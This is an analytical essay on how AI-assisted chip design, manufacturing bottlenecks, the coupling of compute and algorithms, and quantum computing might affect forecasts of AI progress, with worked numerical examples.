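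*OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a GPU that has not yet been released, so these improvements have not yet added any computing power to data centers. The 14 percent is the best result for a single block, and the whole GPU will improve by less unless its other parts improve as much. Still, this is probably the best evidence that AI speeds up chip design, because the models found gains in circuits that experienced engineers had already worked on, and AMD was willing to manufacture the results.

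### How long Jalapeño took

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its Jalapeño chip had gone from design to production in nine months. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gave nine months as the time from initial design to tape-out, which comes well before full production. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tested the chip in OpenAI's labs, counts about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out but still calls this extremely fast.

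The nine-month figure is the better measure of design work, since AI doesn't help much with hiring a team. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved typical development time, which would put the norm at about 18 months. Some of that saving probably didn't come from AI, because OpenAI worked with Broadcom, an experienced chip company, and Jalapeño has a narrower job than a GPU that must also train models and support many kinds of customers.

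The steps after tape-out took longer than the design. Sixteen months from mid-2024 is about the end of October 2025, and OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centers by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. In August 2026 it was still testing whether the chip was ready for mass production, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems that year.

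With a normal design time of 18 months, the whole process would have taken 32 months. Cutting design to 9 months reduces the total to 23, a saving of 28 percent. Halving the design time again would remove another 4.5 months, or 20 percent of the remaining time. Even instant design would leave the 14 months between tape-out and use. That stage might be shorter for a second-generation chip, because the team will have solved some problems the first time.

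After tape-out, AI did help with one job, writing software for the new chip. OpenAI's engineers used its coding models to get three more language models running well on Jalapeño within two months. In selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. This kind of help reaches users quickly because it needs no new factory work.

### Whole chips from a short specification

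Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, automated much more of the process when designing an inference chip called Redwood. *Redwood* (2026) describes how two human architects wrote a specification and an AI system produced everything below it, including the circuit code, the tests, formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. This took less than two weeks.

Redwood currently runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. An FPGA is good for checking that a design works, but it is much slower than a chip made for the purpose. Redwood runs at 250 MHz on the FPGA. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that the company used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it. The company estimates that Redwood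 would have 1.75 times the output of a small Nvidia computer for robots and drones and use about 47 percent less power.

Architect Labs measured the time to a working design, but only projected the manufactured chip's speed and power use. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The projected lead may also shrink, because Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson Orin Nano, with twice the current version's performance, in the first half of 2027. Redwood will probably not reach the market before then if manufacture and testing take as long as they did for Jalapeño.

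Two other projects went further into physical design, but with much simpler chips. In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an AI agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout, ready to send to a factory, in 12 hours. The processor is meant to run at 1.48 GHz and is about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which one person directed a small group of AI agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions. In five weeks they produced an application, a compiler and the design for a small processor, which they submitted to a service that manufactures many small designs together. No human wrote any of the circuit code. But the finished layout has only about 11,000 logic cells, whereas a large AI chip has more than 100 billion transistors. Hickey specializes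 in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software and hardware, so other people might not get the same results.

These projects show that AI can now take a simple chip through every design step, but not how design time grows with chip size. A large chip has more parts that can interfere with each other, and a mistake costs far more. Sequoia Capital cites reports that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have cost more than $10 billion in revenue in 2025. A company with that much at stake will check a design for much longer than a startup would before sending it to the factory.

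### Verification

Checking the design is often the largest part of a chip project. Unlike a software bug, which can be fixed with an update, a bug in a finished chip may force the company to pay for new masks (the patterned plates used to print circuits) and wait months for new chips. If AI writes designs in days but people still need a year to check them, the project still takes about a year.

Hickey's agents dealt with this by writing proofs along with the design. A small, reliable program checked each proof and would reject a false one, however convincing it looked. The person reviewed only the proved statements, to make sure they described what the chip should do. During the mathematical part of the project, the agents and the proof checker caught about 255 errors, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

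However, the proofs covered only part of the processor. In the version Hickey measured, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements (32 percent) came from designs that the proof checker had approved. AI agents had written the rest in ordinary circuit code. Other programs checked that later forms of the design matched that code, which catches translation errors but not errors in the code itself.

Large chip companies mostly rely on testing, and AI can make that faster too. Verification engineers list the behaviors a chip should show and measure what share of them the tests have triggered. *VeriSegue* (2026) presents a system that combines reinforcement learning with a large language model to choose test programs. On CVA6, an open-source processor the system had not seen before, it triggered every listed behavior within an hour in all five runs, compared with two of five for a rival method. The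 system also works on two AI accelerators.

This clearly helps tests cover a known list of behaviors faster. Whether it shortens a commercial project depends on how long engineers spend writing the list and investigating failures. Triggering a behavior also doesn't prove that it is correct in every situation.

### Manufacture, packaging and memory

A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips, spends roughly three months in an advanced factory while machines add and remove hundreds of layers. Faster computing helps with some of the preparation, but the wafer still has to go through every machine. In 2024 Nvidia announced that the chip manufacturer TSMC was starting to use Nvidia's software to calculate mask patterns, and that an AI method had made this already accelerated calculation twice as fast.

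After printing, another supplier or another part of the same company packages the processor, usually next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The number of finished AI chips depends on whichever input runs out first:

finished chips = the smallest of (processors, memory sets, packaging slots)

Suppose suppliers can provide 12 million processors but memory for only 10 million. If AI shrinks the processor so that each wafer yields 14 percent more of them, the supply of processors rises to 13.7 million, but the number of finished chips stays at 10 million.

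Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, who posts online as romeo, described much the same situation before the current shortage. AI chips then used only 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity, and their share grew as fast as suppliers could provide packaging and memory. Dean expected building new factories to become the limit once the spare capacity ran out.

Memory became scarce across the electronics industry in 2026. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December). The shortage has also raised phone and computer prices.

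The memory shortage developed in the same year that OpenAI, AMD and Architect Labs showed how quickly AI can design circuits. Faster design could not prevent it, because the industry already had good memory designs but lacked the factory capacity to make enough chips. HBM makes the shortage worse because it takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, according to Micron, one of the three main memory makers.

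AI companies have coped by outbidding other buyers. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total memory bandwidth shipped in AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Bandwidth is the rate at which memory can supply data, so part of this growth comes from faster memory. But AI companies can't keep outbidding phone makers for long, because if AI already has about half of the capacity, taking the rest would only double its supply. Further growth has to come from new factories or better memory.

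Chip designers can partly avoid the memory shortage. Groq and Cerebras build memory directly into their processors, so they don't need HBM for fast access to data. But this memory takes up processor area, so their designs replace HBM with more processor silicon. Jalapeño's designers reduced how often data has to move, which gets more work out of the available memory. Both approaches use less of a scarce input, and AI could speed up the search for more such designs.

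### Power

Data centers also need electricity, and faster chip design does nothing to speed up the construction of power plants or grid connections. It can raise the amount of computation from each watt. On three open language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in OpenAI's comparison. OpenAI calculated these figures from the rated power of each chip, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the Nvidia chips. Multiplying by the ratings gives the work per chip:

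| Language model | Jalapeño's work per watt, relative to Nvidia | Jalapeño's work per chip, relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7× | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5× | 0.8× |

The value of Jalapeño's design therefore depends on whether a company is short of electricity or of packaged chips. A company short of electricity could serve 50 to 90 percent more users with the same power. One limited to a fixed number of packaged chips would do slightly worse with Jalapeño on the two larger models. AI accounts for only part of the gain in efficiency, since OpenAI attributes it mainly to designing the chip, memory, network and software together for language models.

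### How much comes from density and how much from design

Dean's figures help estimate how faster design could affect the overall trend. With number formats held constant, the performance of a given area of chip has grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Most of this growth came from fitting more transistors into the area, which contributed a factor of about 1.25 a year. Nvidia's designers contributed a factor of about 1.1 a year by getting more computation from each transistor. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.375, slightly above Dean's total.

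Density contributes 0.097 orders of magnitude a year and design 0.041, so design supplies 30 percent of the growth. If AI doubled the pace of design, each year would bring two years of design progress. The annual growth factor from design would rise from 1.1 to 1.1², or 1.21, and the total from 1.38 to 1.51. The table shows this case and several others.

| Assumption | Density per year | Design per year | Performance per area |
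|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 1.25× | 1.10× | 1.38× |
| Design twice as fast | 1.25× | 1.21× | 1.51× |
| Design 2.4 times as fast | 1.25× | 1.26× | 1.57× |
| Density twice as fast | 1.56× | 1.10× | 1.72× |
| Both twice as fast | 1.56× | 1.21× | 1.89× |
| Density slows, design twice as fast | 1.15× | 1.21× | 1.39× |

The third row applies OpenAI's result at AMD, a year of progress in five months, to every part of every chip. The total is still only 1.57. To double the overall pace without any speedup in density, design would have to improve 51 percent a year, more than four times its current pace.

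The last row may be the most realistic. Dean expects density to grow by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 a year on average through 2045 if AGI has not arrived by then, because each new generation of transistors is harder to make. Doubling the pace of design would then roughly maintain the current trend. A forecaster who assumed a fixed hardware trend would be roughly right about hardware progress, despite wrongly assuming that it is independent of AI.

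But the split probably understates designers' contribution. *The pace of progress 4 years later* notes that the performance of AI chips has grown enormously in recent years, partly because designers filled them with systolic arrays, which are grids of simple units that multiply and add. Dean's figure also leaves out the move to shorter numbers. Chips that once worked mainly with 16-bit numbers now also use 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and each halving roughly doubles operations per second.

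If designers halved the length of numbers every four years, this would add a factor of about 1.19 a year and raise the contribution of design from 1.1 to 1.31. Doubling the pace of design would then lift the total from 1.64 to 2.14, a much larger effect than in the table. The halving could not continue for long, because 4-bit numbers leave little room for it. Designers would need to find other savings of similar size, and AI might help them do so.

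### A cheaper route through prices

Price-performance depends on the cost of chip area as well as on performance per area. Dean expects a dollar to buy about 10 percent more chip area each year through 2045. Part of this gain would come from manufacturing getting roughly 5 percent cheaper each year, and the rest from a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margin shrinks.

AI-assisted design could bring that fourfold gain forward. Axios describes Jalapeño as part of a trend of AI companies developing chips to cut costs and depend less on Nvidia. If AI makes competitive chips much cheaper and quicker to design, more companies can develop them, and Nvidia will find it harder to charge high prices. A fourfold gain adds about 7 percent a year to price-performance if it is spread over 20 years and 32 percent a year if it is spread over five, which is more than the table shows for a doubling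 of the design pace.

This would help only while the industry has enough factory capacity. If every new chip company needs the same wafers, memory and packaging, suppliers can raise prices and keep much of the saving. The memory shortage has already given memory makers that opportunity.

### What manufacturing would have to contribute

The number of chips matters as well as their quality. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow about 2.25 times a year, with chips improving 1.35 times a year and production growing 1.65 times. Using Dean's split, production accounts for about 61 percent of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, density for 27 percent and design for 12 percent. These shares would change if the building boom slowed. Dean's median estimate is that production would grow 1.3 times a year if investment levelled off.

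The larger effects in the coupled models therefore require AI to speed up work in factories. Existing factories could probably benefit soonest, because their machines already collect data that AI can search for the causes of defects. If a factory raised the share of chips that work from 70 to 90 percent, it would get 29 percent more working chips from the same wafers. Each factory can make that gain only once, and mature production lines have less room to improve.

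For transistor density to keep growing faster, new generations of transistors would have to arrive more often. AI can suggest materials and simulate how a transistor will behave, but engineers eventually have to make test wafers. If an experiment needs a finished chip and takes three months, a team can run only four in a row each year. Engineers already shorten the wait by running wafers through only some of the manufacturing steps. AI would have to let them run far fewer experiments, either by choosing better ones or by predicting results accurately enough that they could skip many. New printing machines would add further delay.

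For production to grow faster, companies would have to build factories for processors, memory and packaging more quickly, and make more of the machines that go into them. Speeding up only one of these would move the shortage to another. Robots could eventually do much of this work, but the results from OpenAI, AMD and Architect Labs all concern design and software. The 20 percent threshold for hardware research also covers manufacturing research, and is based on the assumption that plentiful AI work on design can make up for slow work in factories. The memory shortage is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

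## Whether hardware and algorithmic progress can be separated

Forecasters usually give hardware and algorithms separate growth rates and multiply them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) follows the same convention, listing compute, algorithms and data as three drivers of progress. Each year, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold, algorithmic efficiency has improved 2- to 6-fold, and training datasets have grown 2.5-fold.

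These rates describe the past reasonably well. But a forecaster who changes one of them and leaves the others alone, for example to see what happens if chips become scarce, assumes that algorithms would have improved at the same pace on different hardware. This is doubtful because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and they favor algorithms that run well on the chips they have.

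### Better algorithms take experiments

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. They use it to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task (measured by how long a person needs) that an AI system can complete half of the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

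dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation resembles the one in METR's model, without the term for researchers. When E grows steadily, A ends up growing λ ÷ β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, effective compute therefore grows at

(1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With that value, almost half of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms, but that part also depends on g, so halving g halves the total growth. If algorithms instead followed a separate trend, halving g would reduce total growth by only 26 percent.

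The model assumes that a software-only acceleration can't happen. Its second equation has no term for researchers, so even a million AI researchers would discover nothing extra without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the model as valid only until such an acceleration begins. As a check, they added OpenAI's staff to the model, which had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But AI researchers could multiply much faster than human staff, so this check doesn't test the most important assumption.

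They tested the first equation on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models share the same algorithms but use different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and one shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. This supports the first equation but provides no evidence for the second, more contested one, since the algorithms don't change within each family.

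Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems that can do month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. The delays are longer if extra compute gradually helps less, which the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest. In that case, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability is seven years instead of two.

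The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute spending is still growing about threefold a year. The past trend, however, seems to have been less steady than assumed. Epoch AI reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so something other than faster growth in compute probably caused the change.

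Whitfill and colleagues also assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. So although their model ties algorithmic progress closely to compute, it does not include any effect of AI on chip progress.

### Algorithms that pay off only in large training runs

Compute would affect algorithmic efficiency even if experiments required no compute, because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same performance.

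Most of the changes they tested saved about the same proportion at every size, and the savings were small. The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to Transformers, the design behind current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the compute of notable models in 2023:

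| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at any size | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress could be as low as 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would deliver in a decade.

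The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. On the other hand, some gains may depend on scale more than the table indicates. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, a fixed twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work that found 7-fold and 20-fold savings, which kept growing with compute.

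This complicates the accounting formula, because measured algorithmic progress can depend on how fast compute grows. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, algorithmic efficiency rises by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't rise at all compared with ordinary Transformers, because the saving over Transformers stays at a factor of two. The 63 percent comes from running the same algorithm with about 4.1 times as much compute each year. If compute had only doubled each year, the apparent algorithmic progress would have been about 27 percent a year. A forecaster who lowers the projected growth of spending or chips should therefore lower projected algorithmic progress too.

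The same problem makes it hard to divide the credit for past progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes gains at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold rise in training compute, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. On a log scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of the combined gain. Kaplan gives most of the credit to algorithms. The two analyses study different models, but part of their disagreement may have no correct answer. If the Transformer was worth little without large training runs, and large runs were worth much less without the Transformer, we can't say how much of the joint gain belongs to each.

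Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual formula is wrong but suggest another reason why past gains depended on scale. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well in large runs. If they had expected to keep the same chips, they might have found algorithms that worked better in small runs. In that case, algorithmic progress could continue during a compute shortage, though in a different direction.

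DeepSeek is a partial test of the idea that scarcity leads to efficiency. Export controls limited the Chinese company's access to advanced chips, yet Epoch AI notes that the final training run of its 671-billion-parameter V3 model took only 2.8 million GPU hours. This gives the idea some support, but the controls did not hold DeepSeek's compute fixed, and the company could build on methods that better-supplied labs had already developed.

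### Can more researchers make up for missing compute?

The damage from a compute slowdown depends on whether labs could compensate with more research labor, including AI labor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so labs should have shifted heavily toward compute if research labor and compute are good substitutes.

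Their first model gives an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58. At that value, when salaries double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee. Any value above one means additional AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of chips.

Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test near the size of the best current models costs more each year because the models keep growing, so the number of such tests is proportional to

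research compute ÷ compute used to train frontier models

On this view, experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, but labs didn't shift toward labor. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, and they are too weak to decide between them. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each lab and year. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, but the second model requires that number to vary. They warn that this could make the second model's estimate badly wrong. The first result also depends on how they calculated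 compute prices. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, which is too close to one to show that labor can replace compute.

How far hardware and algorithmic progress can be separated depends largely on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an important algorithm may look unimpressive in a small test, which would make large experiments hard to avoid. But they reached this conclusion by training tiny models at several sizes and extending the trend. If AI researchers can do the same reliably, a lab may need far fewer large experiments.

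Coupling can therefore make forecasts later as well as earlier. If compute growth slows, a forecaster who keeps algorithms on a fixed trend will expect transformative AI too soon. Forethought adds that evidence on scale can push estimates of software progress in either direction. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures implies that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 13 months with training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months along the actual path of compute. That suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But much larger training runs might reveal algorithms that nobody could have recognized before, so past rates may be a poor guide to what AI researchers could find with the compute of the 2030s.

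### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which algorithms researchers pursue. In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, named this effect and argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had the central method for training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to train large networks. The method became dominant only after 2012, when researchers ran it on GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

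The Transformer probably benefited from the same luck. It processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits a GPU's thousands of parallel circuits, whereas an LSTM has to process the words in order. The 352-fold advantage doesn't include this benefit, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations and ignored how long they took.

Hooker worried that specialized chips would make it increasingly expensive to try ideas that don't rely on large matrix multiplications. For forecasters, this means measured algorithmic progress is progress on GPUs and similar chips. Another kind of hardware might have few useful algorithms at first and then see rapid algorithmic progress, or it might attract too few researchers for anyone to find out whether such progress was possible. The argument is hard to test because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done with decades of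 suitable hardware. It may also weaken if AI makes custom chips cheap to design, since researchers could then build a chip to fit an unusual algorithm.

### When operations per dollar is the wrong unit

Measuring price-performance requires a unit of performance that is comparable across chips. Epoch AI uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. This works fairly well for comparing GPUs, but less well when chips differ in how they store and move data, because a processor waiting for data does no useful work. Even well-tuned training runs typically reach only 35 to 50 percent of a GPU's peak.

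In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also covers memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The choice of unit can matter more than the hardware trend, since these two growth rates differ by 0.25 orders of magnitude, while chip price-performance contributes 0.16 to the worked example at the start.

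Unusual designs make the problem worse. Groq's chips move data very quickly but don't use high-bandwidth memory, so they would score zero on a measure of how fast that memory supplies data. Because of such differences, EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) maps which hardware suits which work instead of producing a single ranking. Better benchmarks still won't show how hardware affected most existing models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, finds no recoverable information about the hardware behind more than 40 percent of models.

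### Photonic, wafer-scale and neuromorphic chips

Photonic chips are the strongest candidate for fitting the existing trend. In 2025 engineers at Lightmatter, an American company, reported in *Nature* that their photonic processor ran existing image and language models almost as accurately as electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a rated peak of about 1.4 trillion per watt. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but this prototype was not ahead of the trend. If later versions overtake GPUs on cost, a forecaster can add them to the price-performance row without waiting for new algorithms.

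Wafer-scale chips, which turn a whole silicon wafer into one processor, also run today's models. In May 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured more than 2,500 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Cerebras's wafer-scale chips, compared with about 1,000 with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some of this advantage may come from software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that a program called TileRT produced up to 500 tokens per second for each user on one ordinary Blackwell server, running a model larger than Maverick.

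A chip that generates each user's response 2.5 times as fast doesn't necessarily do more work per dollar, so these measurements don't show a break in the price-performance trend. But a forecast that counts only operations per dollar would leave out the gain in speed, which matters for experiments and AI agents that have to work in sequence.

Neuromorphic chips need new algorithms before they can contribute to AI progress. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model for Intel's Loihi 2 chip, using a design that avoids matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it was up to three times as fast as Transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy. But the model had only 370 million parameters, and the advantage may disappear in larger models. Neuromorphic hardware could become much cheaper over several years without affecting when transformative AI arrives, and then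 suddenly matter if someone found an algorithm that worked at scale.

### Forecasting the total without its parts

Compute and algorithms have grown together for so long that it is hard to tell their effects apart. A forecaster might reply that a forecast doesn't need to separate them as long as they continue to grow together and the total grows smoothly. Ho and colleagues built their scale of AI capability without assuming how capability depends on time or compute, and Epoch AI extends the resulting trend to get what it calls a naive forecast.

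There is some reason to expect total efficiency gains to be more stable than the separate gains from hardware and algorithms. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes that scaling laws have carried over surprisingly well between different network designs and number formats. When one source of efficiency has run out, engineers have often found another. While investment is still growing, the aggregate trend is probably a better guide to the next year or two than a detailed model full of guessed parameters.

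Progress is not guaranteed to be smooth, however. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated the progress that followed.

The reply is weakest when the forecast concerns a change in only compute or only algorithms. Forethought argues that a government cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than a separate algorithmic trend suggests, because many algorithmic gains depend on larger runs. Restricting algorithmic research while letting compute grow would probably work less well than expected, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. The aggregate trend can't be used to tell the effects of these two policies apart, since it comes from years in which compute and algorithms both grew quickly.

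## Whether quantum computers would speed up AI

Unlike photonic and wafer-scale chips, quantum computers need algorithms of their own. They would affect AI timelines only if those algorithms sped up some part of AI work that takes a lot of computing power, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

### If ordinary chips stall

Some interest in quantum computers comes from the fear that ordinary chips will stop improving. Tim Dettmers, who specializes in running large neural networks efficiently, made this argument in a forum discussion, posting as tim_dettmers while a PhD student. Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, a given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and the speed of light limits how many chips can usefully work together. He expected chips to reach these limits within a couple of years. He thought that about two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic,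 plus one or two from neural networks that spread better across many chips, but that this would still fall far short of a human brain.

The remaining option was quantum computers. He cited Neven's law, the claim that their power grows double-exponentially. Under exponential growth, a machine might become 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times as powerful; under double-exponential growth, 2, 4, 16 and then 256 times. Whether AI would benefit depended on error correction. If the resources it required also grew exponentially, as he thought the data suggested, quantum computers would be useful for chemistry but useless for AI. If those resources grew more slowly, quantum computers would overtake ordinary computers in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037. He therefore thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2035 and 2037, and that it would never arrive if quantum computing failed. Even if error correction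 scaled well, he wasn't sure that anyone could feed data to the machines quickly enough.

Chip progress has not stalled so far, but his two orders of magnitude are close to Forethought's estimate for the current way of making chips, so a slowdown in the 2030s is plausible. A slowdown would make a replacement more valuable, but it would not make quantum computers any better at AI. His definition of AGI was also strict, because it excluded systems that make "silly" mistakes. For systems that solve problems better than people on average, he largely agreed with a fellow researcher's forecast. In a later blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers again bases his skepticism on the fact that computation is physical.

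### Where a quantum algorithm might fit

*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina et al., 2025) surveys the quantum algorithms that could take over a step in building or running a neural network. One such step is clustering, which developers use to remove duplicates and choose good examples from their training data. Ordinary clustering takes time proportional to the number of examples, while the running time of a quantum version, q-means, barely grows with that number. For a text collection of 10¹³ tokens, q-means could save a great deal of time, but only if the data fall into clear clusters and someone builds a suitable quantum memory.

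Grover's algorithm can search an unsorted list of N items in about √N steps, while an ordinary computer needs about N. In principle, this quadratic speed-up could help developers find the best settings for a training run or help an AI agent choose its next action.

The Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd (HHL) algorithm solves certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster than ordinary methods. Alexander Zlokapa and colleagues have proposed using it to train very wide neural networks in time that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. However, Gundlach and colleagues point out that the method gives a trained network's output without producing weights that an ordinary computer could use.

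In *Quantum Agents*, Sultanow, Tehrani and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that pass some of their planning, learning and simulation to a quantum processor. They built three prototypes, and they cite an experiment in which an agent learned faster by exchanging quantum signals with its environment. But most environments where AI agents work, such as websites and code repositories, can't exchange quantum signals. They also suggest that agents could simulate many possible futures in parallel. But each measurement reveals only one outcome, so an agent would have to repeat the simulation many times to compare the possible futures.

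In *Quantum AGI*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) consider an AI whose memory and reasoning are quantum. It might search and estimate faster, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so the system could not freely copy or inspect its own program. That would be a serious commercial drawback, because developers now train a model once and run as many copies as they like. A quantum system could store its weights as ordinary numbers, but it would then have to load them into the quantum processor.

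Researchers can already train small quantum neural networks on today's machines. As these networks grow, the gradients used to train them often shrink almost to zero. In 2024, Joseph Bowles and colleagues carefully benchmarked such methods and found little or no advantage over ordinary ones.

### Simulated molecules as training data

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage in simulating molecules and materials, because electrons obey quantum mechanics. Chemists already use neural networks trained on calculated examples, most of which come from density functional theory. That method is fast but approximate, so the networks learn its errors too. A quantum computer could supply more accurate examples for molecules that approximate methods handle badly, such as enzymes with iron at their center.

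*Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) forecasts when quantum computers will beat ordinary ones at equal cost on chemistry calculations that take less than a month. N is the number of functions used to describe the electrons.

| Ordinary method | How running time grows | Quantum wins, main estimate | Quantum wins, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | N³ | No advantage | After 2050 |
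| Møller-Plesset | N⁵ | After 2050 | 2038 |
| Coupled cluster, the "gold standard" | N⁷ | 2036 | 2034 |
| Full configuration interaction | 4ᴺ | 2032 | 2031 |

Quantum computers would therefore replace the slowest and most accurate methods first, but they would produce few results. By one estimate, calculating an energy for FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that helps to turn nitrogen into ammonia, would take 3.4 × 10⁸ of the most resource-intensive logical operations. At 10⁴ operations a second, that takes nine and a half hours, so one machine could calculate fewer than a thousand such energies a year. Neural networks for chemistry often train on millions of examples, but a few hundred very accurate values could still help to correct a network trained on data from faster, less accurate methods.

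Quantum computers can also learn exponentially faster than ordinary ones from some quantum experiments, but this advantage may not extend beyond physics and chemistry. Both uses could make AI better at designing materials in the 2030s, but they wouldn't make it much cheaper to train or run a general-purpose model.

### Getting data in and answers out

The amplitudes of 44 qubits can represent 10¹³ numbers. But the numbers start out on ordinary disks, and without special hardware the quantum computer has to process them one by one. At 10⁴ logical operations a second, a single pass would take about 32 years, so it would hardly matter if the algorithm then finished in a few dozen steps.

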